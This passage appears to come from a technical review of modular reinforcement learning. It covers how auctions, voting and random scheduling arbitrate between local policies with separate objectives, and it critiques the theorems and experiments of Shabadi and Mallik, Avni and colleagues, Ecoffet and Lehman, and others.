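In both Cat Feeder and Assault, intermediate interval lengths work best. With shorter intervals, control switches too often, and with longer ones, the system cannot switch often enough to serve every objective.

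*Decoupled Planning*, by Avni and colleagues, shows how switching between policies can go wrong. In its example, a coffee robot has one policy that always takes the shortest path to a delivery point on the left and another that does the same for a point on the right. If the policies take turns at every step, the robot can move back and forth forever between two intermediate positions. Letting each policy act three times in a row solves the problem in this office, but Avni and colleagues note that this may fail when the layout or the objectives change.

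One policy can win several auctions in a row, so control does not have to alternate. But if two policies bid similar amounts, a short interval between auctions can still make the robot turn back before it arrives. Videos of the trained policies show that they tend to take control when they can collect a reward within the interval. With an interval of τ = 5, a policy can finish the trip to a cat four steps away without having to win another auction.

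With a long interval, the system cannot react to new information about urgency between auctions. With τ = 50, a request with 20 steps left would expire if its policy lost the next auction, unless the winner happened to pass that cat.

Changing τ also changes the total penalty for bidding. With τ = 10 instead of 5, a policy is penalized in at most 20 auctions during a request's lifetime instead of 40. If ρ stays the same, the policies then have less reason to bid low, which makes the effect of switching hard to separate from the effect of the smaller total penalty. The best interval also depends on the environment. Shabadi and Mallik use 5 steps in Cat Feeder and 15 in Assault, and a designer would probably have to find a new value for each application.

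### Why the other methods scored so low

Shabadi and Mallik suspect that the single policy suffers from a credit assignment problem, meaning difficulty determining which earlier action led to a reward. This is harder when several cats or enemies can produce rewards in the same run. In Assault, a missile also takes time to hit its target, and the learner receives only one frame at a time. If it fires again before the first missile hits, it may credit the wrong shot. A local policy has an easier task because its rewards mostly concern one target.

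This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it separately. Giving the learner several frames at once might solve part of the problem in Assault without splitting up the objectives.

Reward shaping may also matter in Cat Feeder. A local policy earns a reward for approaching its own cat, but a single policy has no assigned cat, so the designer has to decide which one it should approach. In their five-seed experiments, Shabadi and Mallik found that the single policy scored −48.75 without shaping, −44.34 with a reward for approaching the cat whose request expired soonest, and 22.17 with a reward for approaching the nearest cat. The last variant's gain of about 71 points is larger than the remaining gap of about 57 to All-Pay. Much of the bidding policies' success may therefore come from better shaping, which is easier to design when each objective has its own policy.

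The nearest-cat variant was also very unreliable. If its spread of 36.34 is a standard deviation, at least one of the five runs must have scored close to 40 or more, while others did far worse, so some single policies may have come close to the Winner-Pays average.

Shabadi and Mallik tuned the single policy for Cat Feeder using 40 trials of an automatic search, which selected a discount factor of 0.963, compared with 0.99 for the bidding policies. At 0.963, a cat missed 100 steps in the future counts about 2 per cent as much as one missed immediately, compared with 37 per cent at 0.99. The tuned policy therefore had little incentive to plan for distant deadlines.

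Shabadi and Mallik used Rosero and colleagues' code for the Deep W-Network. They attribute the network's low score to the long runs and to objectives with similar Q-values. In most states, losing control for one step makes little difference to a cat's policy, so the urgency scores do little to help the system choose. A request close to its deadline should still have a high score, but such states are rare, and the network may not learn to recognise them.

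Lack of training does not explain the result. In the first version of the paper, the Deep W-Network trained on Cat Feeder for 50 million steps, about an eighth as many as the bidding policies. In the revision, it trained for 500 million steps, but its average score was still below zero.

### Does attention pooling explain the lead?

The single policy had no attention pooling, which gives the bidding policies another possible advantage. Shabadi and Mallik tested how much pooling mattered by removing it from the bidding policies in Cat Feeder. They also trained policies that could observe only their own objective. The five-seed scores were:

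| Version of the bidding policies | All-Pay | Winner-Pays |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.46 ± 3.68 | 51.17 ± 4.49 |
| Without pooling | 48.78 ± 47.10 | 58.41 ± 5.09 |
| Own objective only | 69.73 ± 3.57 | 67.21 ± 5.75 |

Pooling makes a large difference under All-Pay. Without it, the results vary so much between seeds that they overlap with those of the best single policy. Under Winner-Pays, the policies do slightly better without pooling, both here and in the ten-seed experiments, so pooling cannot explain why Winner-Pays beats the single policy.

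The last row is more surprising. Under Winner-Pays, the policies that could see only their own cat scored 16 points higher than the standard ones, even though Shabadi and Mallik argue that a policy should have information about the other objectives, because it needs to bid less when the robot is already heading toward its target. Under All-Pay, the policies with the restricted view scored 10 points lower, and in Assault the differences were within the spread. The Winner-Pays result is encouraging for modular design because a policy that needs information about only its own objective is simpler to build and reuse, but even these policies learned their bids against one another.

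### A missing comparison

Shabadi and Mallik did not compare their policies with a simple scheduling rule. In Cat Feeder, the robot knows where every cat is and how long each request has left, so it could always walk to the nearest cat or use the least-slack rule, which the paper discusses in its theoretical part. A request's slack is the time until it expires minus the time needed to reach the cat. Under the least-slack rule, the robot considers only the requests it can still reach in time and serves the one with the least slack.

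With eight cats spread at random over 900 cells, the nearest is typically about seven steps away. This rough estimate assumes that the robot moves one cell per step and that a new request replaces each one that ends. A robot that always walked to the nearest cat could then feed well over 100 cats in 2,000 steps, while one that fed none would score about −80. Both numbers would be closer to zero if new requests arrived more slowly. Until a rule like this is tested, 72.52 could be a good score or only better than two weak alternatives.

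### Other systems that learn to bid

No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments. Other researchers have trained agents to bid for the right to act, but those agents shared a single goal.

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent one fixed way of changing the state. The winner of an auction makes its change and then "sells" the new state to the winner of the next auction. Its profit is

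r + γ·(highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid now)

Suppose the last step of a task earns 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent that can take this step should bid 10 for the chance. The agent before it then receives 0.9 × 10 = 9 for preparing the state, so it should bid 9. The final reward thus reaches agents that acted much earlier, without a central learner to work out how much each one contributed.

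Chang and colleagues prove that every agent bidding its optimal Q-value for the whole task is a Nash equilibrium. They also give each agent an identical copy. This makes the two highest bids equal, so the winner pays what the previous winner should receive.

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) apply this design to agents built on large language models. They object that identical copies reduce every winner's profit to zero, which gives agents no reason to take part. But an agent without competitors can bid almost nothing, leaving earlier agents unable to cover their costs. They therefore use agents with similar abilities but different costs and reliability.

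The language models stay fixed, and a small network learns each agent's bids. It estimates the value of winning and multiplies this by a factor below 1, because an agent that pays the full value of winning makes no profit. Gemp and colleagues tried four ways of choosing this factor, including PPO. In their experiments, the auctions solved more tasks than centrally organised systems and left the agents a profit. But all the agents work towards the same task reward, so the experiments do not test how well learned bids settle conflicts between different objectives.

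## Whether bids are honest and comparable

An auction serves the most urgent objective only if the policy with the most at stake bids the most. Shabadi and Mallik prove a theorem about this for each of their two auctions. They call the resulting bids truthful, but economists use that word for a stronger property. Even a truthful bid is in units that the policy's designer chose.

### Control gain

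Both theorems measure what is at stake by control gain, G. This is the difference between two values at the start of a bidding interval of τ steps:

- **The winning value** is the most that an objective can expect if its own policy chooses the next τ actions.
- **The losing value** is what the objective can expect if another policy chooses them for its own benefit. With several rivals, it is the lowest of the values they would leave.

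Each value includes the rewards during the interval and the expected reward for the rest of the run, when all policies keep bidding in equilibrium.

For example, suppose one cat is four steps to the robot's left and its request expires in five steps. Another cat is four steps to the right and its request expires in 100 steps. The first cat's policy has an expected return of 50 if it wins and −50 if it loses, so its control gain is 100. The second cat's policy has an expected return of 50 either way, because the robot can feed the first cat and still reach the second in time. Its control gain is about 0, ignoring discounting, shaping rewards and later charges.

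Control gain resembles the urgency score in W-learning but covers τ steps instead of one. It also doesn't assume that the losing policy will have full control afterwards, so it accounts for later bids that the policy is expected to lose.

With more than two policies, the losing value is pessimistic because it is based on the worst possible winner. Suppose seven cats sit together in one corner and an eighth sits in the opposite corner. For each of the seven cats' policies, the worst winner is the eighth cat's policy, so the control gain is high, even though the robot would still go to the seven cats' corner if any of the other six won. In a real auction, a policy's loss depends on which policy wins. The theorems use the fixed worst case instead, so for three or more policies they apply to a simplified auction.

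### The Winner-Pays theorem

Under Winner-Pays, a policy that wins with a bid of b is better off by G − ρ·b than if it had lost. The theorem concerns pure equilibria, in which each policy makes a fixed bid instead of drawing one at random. It states that the policy with the largest control gain wins if two conditions hold:

1. The penalty for the maximum bid, ρ·β, is larger than every policy's control gain.
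2. The largest control gain exceeds the second largest by more than ρ.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in equilibrium the policy with the largest gain, G₁, loses to a rival with a smaller gain, G₂, that bids b. The charge ρ·b cannot exceed G₂, or the rival would do better by losing. By the first condition, b is then below the maximum, so the policy with gain G₁ could bid b + 1 and win. That would leave it with at least G₁ − G₂ − ρ, which is positive by the second condition. It would therefore do better by raising its bid, so the original bids were not an equilibrium.

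This argument covers a rival that bids strictly more, but not one that ties. A counterexample that is not in the paper shows that ties matter. Let ρ = 0.5 and β = 12, and let two policies have gains of 5.9 and 5.25. Both conditions hold, because 0.5 × 12 = 6 is more than 5.9, and the gains differ by 0.65. Now suppose both policies bid 10. The table shows what each can expect, compared with losing, if it changes its bid while the other still bids 10:

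| Bid | Policy with gain 5.9 | Policy with gain 5.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 (a tie) | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 0.4 | −0.25 |
| 12 | −0.1 | −0.75 |

Neither policy can improve on a bid of 10, so this is a pure equilibrium, and the more urgent policy wins only half the time. The theorem is false as stated, but easy to repair. In a two-way tie, raising the bid by 1 doubles the chance of winning and is worthwhile if G₁ − ρ·b is more than 2ρ. Since ρ·b is at most G₂, it is enough for the gains to differ by more than 2ρ. Ties between more policies are easier to break, because a higher bid improves the chance of winning by more.

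In Cat Feeder, where ρ is 0.1, the repaired condition requires a difference of only 0.2. That is tiny compared with a reward of 50, so ties of this kind are a minor problem there.

### The All-Pay theorem

Under All-Pay, no set of fixed bids is stable. If policy 1 bids just enough to beat policy 2, policy 2 pays its bid without winning, so it drops its bid to 0. Policy 1 can then win with a bid just above 0, which policy 2 can easily beat, and so on.

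The theorem assumes at least three policies, with G₁ larger than G₂ and G₂ larger than all other gains. There is then exactly one equilibrium, in which the first two policies draw their bids at random. The most urgent policy wins with probability

1 − G₂ / (2·G₁)

Shabadi and Mallik take the equilibrium from a 1996 analysis of all-pay auctions by Baye, Kovenock and de Vries. If the two largest gains are 10 and 6 and ρ is 0.1, it looks like this:

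1. Policy 1 draws its bid uniformly between 0 and G₂/ρ = 60.
2. Policy 2 bids 0 with probability (G₁ − G₂)/G₁ = 0.4. Otherwise, it draws its bid from the same range as policy 1.
3. All other policies bid 0.

Policy 1 wins whenever policy 2 bids 0, and half of the remaining auctions, so it wins with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Neither policy can do better by changing its bids. If policy 2 bids b, it wins with probability b/60. Its expected gain is 6 × b/60 = 0.1·b, which equals the charge for the bid, so it breaks even on average whatever it bids in this range. Policy 1 comes out ahead by 4 on average whatever it bids.

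The less urgent policy still wins three auctions in ten. The more urgent policy wins 55 per cent of the time when the gains are 10 and 9, and 97 per cent when they are 100 and 6.

In this equilibrium, a single bid is a poor measure of how urgent a policy's request is. Policy 1 draws its bid from the same range whether its own gain is 10 or 100, because the range depends only on policy 2's gain. A third policy always bids 0, even if its gain is 5.9.

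The theorem also requires real-valued bids, whereas in the experiments the All-Pay policies chose from a small set of bid levels. (This makes finer bids an unlikely reason for All-Pay's higher score in Cat Feeder.)

### A maximum bid that is too low

The first condition of the Winner-Pays theorem fails by a wide margin in Cat Feeder. The charge for the maximum bid is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, but feeding a cat earns 50, and a policy whose request is about to expire can have a control gain of 100. The paper does not make this comparison, but it requires only the settings the paper reports.

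Suppose two policies have gains of 100 and 20. Under both Winner-Pays and All-Pay, each bids the maximum of 6, because a lower bid would give up the chance of a gain much larger than the 0.6 penalty. A random draw then decides between a cat that is about to leave and one with a fifth as much at stake. The equilibrium in the theorem would require bids of up to 20/0.1 = 200, so the theorem needs a condition on β that the paper does not state.

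The theorem's first condition requires ρ to be larger than G₁/β, where G₁ is the largest gain and β is the maximum bid. The second requires the two largest gains to differ by more than ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a designer would need a maximum bid of more than 1,000 to cover a gain of 100. With β = 6, dividing all rewards by 200 would also satisfy the first condition, but whole-number bids would then be too coarse. Together, the two conditions mean that at β = 6 the theorem can only separate gains that differ by more than a sixth of the larger one, whatever the value of ρ. To exclude ties as well, the gains have to differ by more than a third of the larger one.

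The trained policies do not always bid the maximum. This may be partly because training includes a small bonus for varied decisions. The two theorems cannot explain the good scores in Cat Feeder, because their conditions do not hold there.

### When the auction agrees with the least-slack rule

The least-slack rule measures urgency more simply, by how much time would remain before a goal's deadline after travelling to it. Shabadi and Mallik compare their auction with this rule in a deterministic environment with stationary goals. Reaching goal i in time earns a reward of r_i, and missing it brings a penalty of M. An optimal policy then visits the goals in some order along shortest paths, since a detour can only cause delay. Finding the best order can take a very long time, so simple rules are useful.

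They consider a state in which one goal is critical, meaning that its slack is between 0 and τ, while every other goal has a slack of more than τ. They also assume that M is larger than any reward. The argument has three steps:

1. If the critical goal's policy loses the next interval, the robot misses the goal, so its control gain is at least M.
2. Every other goal can wait for one interval, so its control gain is less than its reward.
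3. The critical goal therefore has the largest gain, by more than M minus the largest reward. If ρ is smaller than this difference, its policy wins under Winner-Pays.

The least-slack rule picks the same goal. Under All-Pay, the critical goal's policy is only more likely to win than the others.

The second step is not quite right, because a goal with a slack of more than τ cannot always be postponed. When the robot walks away from a goal, the remaining time shrinks and the distance grows, so the slack can fall by 2 at every step. Let τ = 5, with a reward of 50 and a penalty of 60 for each goal. Goal A is four steps to the left with a deadline of 5, so its slack is 1. Goal B is ten steps to the right with a deadline of 17, so its slack is 7. If the robot fetches A first, it reaches B at t = 18, which is too late. Each goal's policy has a gain of 110, so the auction may pick either, whereas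 the least-slack rule picks A. A goal needs a slack of at least 2τ to be sure of remaining reachable after its policy loses an interval, and its policy must still win later auctions.

Cat Feeder is outside this special case, since its cats move and the penalty for missing one equals the reward for feeding it.

### What economists mean by truthful

Shabadi and Mallik call bidding truthful when a policy bids high only if the reward it can earn outweighs the charge. In auction theory, a rule is truthful if bidders do best by bidding exactly what the prize is worth to them, whatever the others bid.

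Winner-Pays does not have this property. Suppose the gains are 10 and 6, ρ is 0.5, and the maximum bid is high enough. In one equilibrium, policy 1 bids 12 and policy 2 bids 11, so policy 1 pays 6 for a gain of 10. To bid its full value, policy 1 would have to bid 20, and it would then pay 10 and make no profit. It instead bids just enough to beat its rival, so it has to learn how its rival bids.

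A second-price auction removes this need. The highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose bids are in units of reward and winning is worth 10 to a policy. Raising its bid to 20 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between 10 and 20, and the policy then pays more than winning is worth. Lowering its bid to 5 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between 5 and 10, and the policy then loses an auction it would have profited from winning. A bid of 10 is therefore at least as good as any other, whatever the rivals bid. The policy doesn't need to know anything about them, which would help companies that build policies separately.

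Chang and colleagues used second-price auctions for agents that buy and sell states while working towards a common goal. If the value of winning were fixed at each agent's optimal Q-value, honest bidding would be best whatever the others did. But part of that value comes from selling the next state, so it depends on later bids. Honest bidding is therefore only a Nash equilibrium.

The auction also has worse equilibria. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first agent wins and pays the second's bid of 0. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid, and the agent that values winning less gets to act. Chang and colleagues add identical copies of agents, which puts competitive pressure on such a bidder because its copy values winning just as much and can compete for it.

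One test was a choice between four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The learned bids were closer to these values in a second-price auction with copies than in a first-price auction or a second-price auction without copies. A longer task, in which the agents had to move right along a chain of states to reach a reward of 0.8, was harder. When each winner paid its own bid and there were no copies, the agents learned to bid almost nothing. In one second-price version, the bids were close to the true values, but the agent for moving left still bid more than the agent for moving right, so the wrong action won.

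In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) later studied the related question of whether a learning algorithm can change how it makes one decision without affecting the others.

Second-price auctions would work less well for local policies with conflicting objectives. With three or more policies, a policy may lose a lot if one rival wins and nothing if another does, so no single number is its honest bid. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism addresses this by having every bidder report a value for each possible outcome and pay for the loss that its report causes the others. But this requires adding up the bidders' values, which must therefore be in the same unit. Chang and colleagues' agents meet this condition because they share one reward, but policies whose designers chose different reward scales do not.

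### Multiplying one objective's rewards by ten

In the earlier All-Pay auction with gains of 10 and 6, the second policy wins 30 per cent of the time. If its designer multiplies its rewards by ten, the gains become 10 and 60, and it wins with probability 1 − 10/120, or about 92 per cent, although nothing in the environment has changed. Under Winner-Pays, it then always wins, provided that the maximum bid is high enough.

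The penalty does not prevent this, because a penalty of 6 is small relative to a possible gain of 60. How much a policy will bid depends on G/ρ, so multiplying its ρ by ten as well would restore the original behaviour. A separate ρ for each policy would therefore act as an exchange rate between objectives, but someone who knows all the objectives would have to set it.

The problem does not arise in Cat Feeder, where every policy has the same rewards. Shabadi and Mallik leave objectives of different kinds for future work and suggest that a strict order of priority, such as putting safety first, may suit some of them.

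Threshold budgets avoid this problem because they are shares of the total budget, not amounts of reward. But they also don't reflect real differences in importance, so a missed cat counts as much as a missed fire alarm.

### Five properties that no rule can combine

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argued that the problem of scale has no perfect solution. They treated the local policies as voters and the arbitration rule as an election. Simpkins and Isbell list the five properties that the argument asks of a rule:

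- **Universality:** it works for any set of policies.
- **Unanimity:** if every policy prefers action A, the system carries out A.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the choice between A and B does not depend on whether some action C is available.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying one policy's Q-values does not change the choice.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single policy always gets its way.

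With three or more actions, no rule has all five properties. This is a version of a theorem about elections by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

The conflict is mainly between scale invariance and independence. Suppose one policy prefers A to B by 3 points and another prefers B to A by 5. If scales and zero points have no meaning, a designer could stretch the 3 to 300, so the rule can use only the fact that the policies disagree. Independence forbids judging the size of the 3-point gap by comparison with a third action C, even if the first policy rates C 300 points below both. Only the rankings remain, and majority voting on rankings can produce a cycle. If three policies rank the actions A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

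Each rule lacks at least one of the properties. Summing Q-values has every property except scale invariance. Multiplying them is scale-invariant, because scaling one policy's values by ten multiplies every action's product by ten. But multiplication only makes sense if all the values are positive, so it lacks universality. In Cat Feeder, where a missed cat counts as −50, a designer would first have to add a constant to each policy's values, and the choice of constant would affect the result.

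The argument applies to rules that choose an action from the policies' current preferences. It does not rule out a reward for the system as a whole, or a random choice. Bhat and colleagues themselves proposed treating arbitration as scheduling, with explicit trade-offs between objectives.

### Giving the arbiter its own reward

Simpkins and Isbell take this approach and give up non-dictatorship. Their arbiter, which learns whether the rabbit should follow its food policy or its wolf policy, is in effect a dictator with its own reward. It is robust to reward scales because it never compares the two policies' Q-values. Its scores were also the same whether the policies learned with Q-learning or Sarsa, while that choice made a large difference when the Q-values were summed.

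The arbiter's reward now sets the exchange rate between the objectives. It is 1 for finding food, 0.5 for a step without food or wolf, and 0 for meeting the wolf. Simpkins and Isbell suggest thinking of this reward as the score in a video game or asking why each objective matters. The rabbit both eats and flees to stay alive, but a robot that has to feed cats and clean floors for different people may have no such common reason.

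Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this arbiter on a similar rabbit world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert. Reward scales indeed did not affect it, but it learned slowly and ended with poor policies. They attribute this to giving one policy full control at a time. If a wolf is always close, the rabbit can never safely follow its food policy, and its wolf policy does not take food into account.

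Their own arbiter instead gives each policy a weight between 0 and 1 in every state and carries out the action with the largest weighted sum of Q-values. It learns the weights from a reward for the whole system. The weighted sum allows compromises that neither policy would propose. Unequal weights can also free an agent stuck between two goals. Suppose one policy values going left at 1, going right at 0 and staying at 0.9, while the other values them at 0, 1 and 0.9. With weights of 1 and 0.1, going left scores 1 and staying scores 0.99, so the agent moves left.

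In the experiments, this arbiter did well even when the policies had very different reward scales, and it learned faster if some of them were already trained. A monolithic deep Q-network eventually reached a similar score but needed more training. Both arbiters depend on a reward for the whole system, and each learns to use one particular set of policies.

### Voting with equal budgets or equal spread

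Sometimes nobody can write such a reward. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, studied an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. Utilitarianism counts all harm, while many deontological theories object mainly to harm that the agent itself causes, and there is no obvious way to convert one theory's rewards into the other's. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore propose a principle they call proportional say, under which each theory has influence in proportion to its credence (the designer's degree of belief in it), whatever the scale of its rewards.

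Their first method, Nash voting, gives each theory the same budget of votes for a run. At every step, a theory can vote any amount for or against each action, and the size of those votes is subtracted from its budget. The system multiplies each theory's votes by its credence, adds up the results for each action, and carries out the action with the highest total. Reinforcement learning trains each theory's voting policy to maximise that theory's own rewards. Multiplying a theory's rewards by ten changes nothing, since its budget stays the same.

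They tested the method on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent flips a switch that sends it towards one other person. When there is only one decision, both theories use their whole voting budget on it, so the theory with the higher credence wins whether X is 2 or 200. If a second trolley problem follows and the number of people in it is still unknown, the theories save votes when the stakes are low, and the first decision starts to depend on X.

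Nash voting also fails to find compromises. In another version, two people stand on the side track, and the agent can instead stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the rails:

| | Push the man | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Flipping the switch is a reasonable compromise if X is large, but Nash voting almost never chose it. The theory with the higher credence can always outvote the other, so it gains nothing by accepting less than its favourite option. Theories trained without information about which opponent they faced voted less tactically and sometimes chose the switch. Ecoffet and Lehman also had difficulty getting the training to settle. They worry that a theory might create emergencies for its rival to make it use up its votes, but they did not test this.

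Their second method, variance voting, takes the choice of votes away from the theories. It calculates them directly from the Q-values:

vote of theory i for action a = C_i · (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i

Here C_i is the credence, μ_i(s) is the average of the theory's Q-values in state s, and σ_i measures how widely they spread around that average. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies σ_i by ten too, so the votes stay the same. As with summing, the Q-values have to be on-policy.

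If we treat the problem in the table as a single decision, with X = 5 and equal credences, both theories have a spread of 1.7. The switch scores 0.39 in total and the other two actions score −0.20 each, so the agent chooses the switch, which is the compromise.

The method calculates σ_i from the average variance over all the states that the agent encounters, so a theory still has more influence in states where more is at stake for it. Take the original trolley problem with equal credences, and suppose the number of people in danger, X, is 2 in half of all runs and 10 in the other half. Then σ_i is 3.2 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. After division by σ_i, the difference between the two actions is 1/0.5 = 2 for deontology in every run. For utilitarianism, it is 1/3.2 = 0.3 when X is 2 and 9/3.2 = 2.8 when X is 10. The agent therefore flips the switch only when ten people are in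 danger.

Variance voting violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding an action that neither theory favors can change the decision. Ecoffet and Lehman add a "doomsday" action worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. It is never the best choice under either theory, but in the example above it raises utilitarianism's spread to about 140 and deontology's to 4.5. With ten people in danger, the difference between flipping the switch and doing nothing, divided by the spread, is now 0.06 for utilitarianism and 0.22 for deontology, so the agent does not flip the switch. Nash voting did not have this problem in their test. They suspect, but have not proved, that it satisfies independence but can violate unanimity.

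If a designer used variance voting for local policies, adding a dangerous move to a robot's options could change how it treats its cats, even if it never made that move. Equal influence may also be the wrong aim. A policy that keeps the robot off squeaky floorboards would have as much influence as one that feeds a cat, unless the designer gave the floorboard policy a smaller weight.

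## Scheduling policies without bids

Bids, Q-values and urgency scores all depend on the objectives, so a designer has to consider whether they are comparable across objectives. In *Decoupled Planning*, Avni and colleagues avoid this question with a scheduler that ignores the objectives. At every step, it picks one local policy, and the system carries out that policy's action. The scheduler has access only to the number of policies and its own earlier choices, not to the graph, the system's position or the policies' targets.

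As in auction-based scheduling, the system moves on a finite graph with no random transitions, and a run either meets or fails each objective. Each policy would meet its own objective if it always had control. The question is whether the policies still meet all the objectives when they share control.

### Fixed turns and random turns

When the coffee robot's two policies took strict turns, the robot could move back and forth forever between the two intermediate positions and never reach the left or right delivery point, even though each policy had control half the time.

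Suppose the robot starts at one of these positions and the scheduler tosses a fair coin at every step to choose a policy. At each intermediate position, one of the two policies would move the robot to its delivery point in one step, so the robot has an even chance of reaching a delivery point at every step. The probability that it is still between the points after ten steps is 1/1024. It also eventually reaches the other point with probability 1. If each policy keeps the robot at its own point whenever it has control there, visiting both takes 14 steps on average, compared with 4 by the shortest route.

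Longer fixed turns would work in this office, but Avni and colleagues prove that no fixed order of turns works for every graph and every pair of policies. Suppose a robot at a hub can stay or move to either of two neighbouring vertices, and each policy has one of them as its target. A designer who knows the order of turns can build policy 1 to leave for its target only at steps when policy 2 has control, and to stay otherwise. Policy 2 likewise leaves only when policy 1 has control. Each policy would reach its target if it ran alone, but together they never leave the hub.

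These policies are contrived, but the coffee robot's policies fall into a similar pattern by accident. Choosing turns at random prevents this pattern because nobody can time a policy to match turns that have not been drawn yet. The alternative is to build policies that succeed in any order of turns. In the coffee robot's office, both policies would then have to circle the building in the same direction, so somebody would have to design them together.

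A random scheduler can choose some policies more often than others. Avni and colleagues call a scheduler fair if, at every step, each policy has a probability of at least some ε > 0 of being chosen, whatever happened before.

### Policies that wait too long

Random turns are still not enough if designers may build any policy. Suppose a robot has to visit both a charger and a gate infinitely often. From a hall, it can enter the charger's lobby or the gate's lobby. In a lobby, it can wait, return to the hall, or go on to the charger or gate. The charger and the gate both lead back to the hall.

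The charger's policy tries to reach the charger each time the robot is in the hall. On the nth attempt, it moves the robot into the charger's lobby and waits n steps before going on to the charger. If it always had control, the robot would visit the charger infinitely often, at longer and longer intervals. The gate's policy does the same with the gate and its lobby, and it takes the robot out of the charger's lobby whenever it gets a turn there.

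For the nth attempt to succeed, the charger's policy must get n + 2 turns in a row: one to enter the lobby, n to wait and one to go on. With a fair coin, the probability of this is 1/2ⁿ⁺². The probabilities for all attempts add up to 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4, so the robot has at least a 75 per cent chance of never reaching the charger. Because this sum is finite, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that the probability of the robot visiting the charger infinitely often is zero.

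Avni and colleagues prove this in general. There is a graph on which every random scheduler fails for some pair of Büchi objectives and some pair of policies, even though each policy succeeds alone and one path could meet both objectives. The proof has two cases:

1. The scheduler may have a positive probability of picking the same policy forever from some step on. The other policy then fails with at least that probability.
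2. Otherwise, long unbroken runs of turns for one policy become as unlikely as we like. The nth wait can then be so long that the nth attempt succeeds with a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. These probabilities add up to 1/2, so a policy may fail to reach its target even once.

(The paper's introduction gives a different example, in which the policy leaves its lobby only at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With a fair coin, that policy would succeed. At each of those times, the robot is in the right lobby with a probability of about one third, and the right policy has control half the time. About one in six of these moments therefore leads to a visit, and there are infinitely many of them. The formal proof uses growing waits instead.)

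### Conventions

If unrestricted policies can fail, designers have to accept some restriction. Avni and colleagues look for conventions, an idea they take from the philosopher David Lewis. A convention here is a restriction that everyone agrees on before knowing the graph, the scheduler or the objectives. Two friends who cannot talk to each other can still meet if both go to their usual meeting place. Similarly, each designer can follow the convention without knowing the other policies' objectives.

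The convention depends on the family of objectives:

| Objectives | Restriction on each policy | Information needed at runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | The expected time to the next target stays below a fixed limit | The path so far |
| Co-Büchi | The policy follows a randomly drawn path and draws again after a conflict | Also its own earlier choices and when it had control |
| Parity | The policy draws a plan for every participant and draws again after a conflict | Also how many policies there are and which one had control at each step |

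All three conventions assume a strongly connected graph.

### A limit on waiting for Büchi objectives

The waiting policy failed because it had to count ever-longer waits, which a policy with finite memory cannot do. If a finite-memory policy can reach its target from wherever the other policies leave the system, then its expected time to the next target, when it has control throughout, never exceeds some fixed limit L, which is all the convention requires.

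The proof relies on long blocks of consecutive turns. Under a fair scheduler, a policy gets the next k turns with probability at least εᵏ. This bound does not shrink over time, so such blocks almost surely occur infinitely often. A policy with a limit of L reaches its target within a block of 2L turns with probability at least 1/2, so infinitely many blocks almost surely produce infinitely many visits. The same is true of every policy, so the system meets all the objectives.

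Designers can therefore build their policies with any standard tool, so one designer may use reinforcement learning while another uses formal methods. The policies do not have to communicate or keep track of which one had control.

The guarantee can take a very long time to have any effect. For the coffee robot, a block of three turns is always enough, and its probability is 1/8. With ten equally likely policies and a target 20 steps away, the probability of a long enough block falls to 1 in 10²⁰. This is a worst case, since the other policies may happen to move the system closer to the target. But Avni and colleagues acknowledge that the expected time until their method settles is probably exponential in the size of the system. They suggest that reinforcement learning techniques might speed it up.

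A simple improvement is to let the scheduler favour whichever policy had the last turn. This is still fair as long as every other policy keeps a positive probability of being chosen. If the scheduler repeats its last choice 95 per cent of the time, a policy that gets one turn has about a 38 per cent chance of also getting the next 19. This has a similar effect to a long bidding interval.

### A common path for co-Büchi objectives

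A co-Büchi objective requires the system to settle among good vertices, so the policies have to agree on where to settle. Suppose one policy has to bring the coffee robot to the left point and keep it there, while the other may keep it at either point. Staying at the left point would meet both objectives. But if the second policy always heads for the right point, a random scheduler keeps moving the robot back and forth, and the robot meets neither objective. Limiting the policies' memory would not help, because both already choose their moves by position alone.

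Under the convention for co-Büchi objectives, each policy works as follows:

1. It draws a random path that leads to a cycle without any of its own bad vertices.
2. When it has control, it takes the next step on this path.
3. When another policy has control, it compares that policy's step with the next step on its own path. If they differ, it draws a new path from the current position.

Suppose the robot is at the left-hand intermediate position. Policy 1 has drawn the path to the left point, and policy 2 the path to the right point. Policy 1 gets control and moves the robot left. This conflicts with policy 2's path, so policy 2 draws again. If it draws the path that stays at the left point, the conflict ends and the robot never leaves. If it draws a path to the right again, it will move the robot away when it next has control, which leads to more conflicts and draws.

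To prove that this ends in agreement, Avni and colleagues treat the robot's position and all the policies' paths together as one state of a finite Markov chain. Once all the policies follow the same path, no conflicts can occur, so they never draw again. From any other state, there is some chance of reaching agreement. All the policies that notice the next conflict may happen to draw the same path, one that suits everybody. If one of these policies then has control for long enough, the remaining policies notice a conflict too and may draw the same path. A finite chain that always has some chance of reaching agreement almost surely reaches it. (In the printed proof, the other policies adopt the path of the policy in control, but that path may violate their objectives. The order of events described here avoids this problem.)

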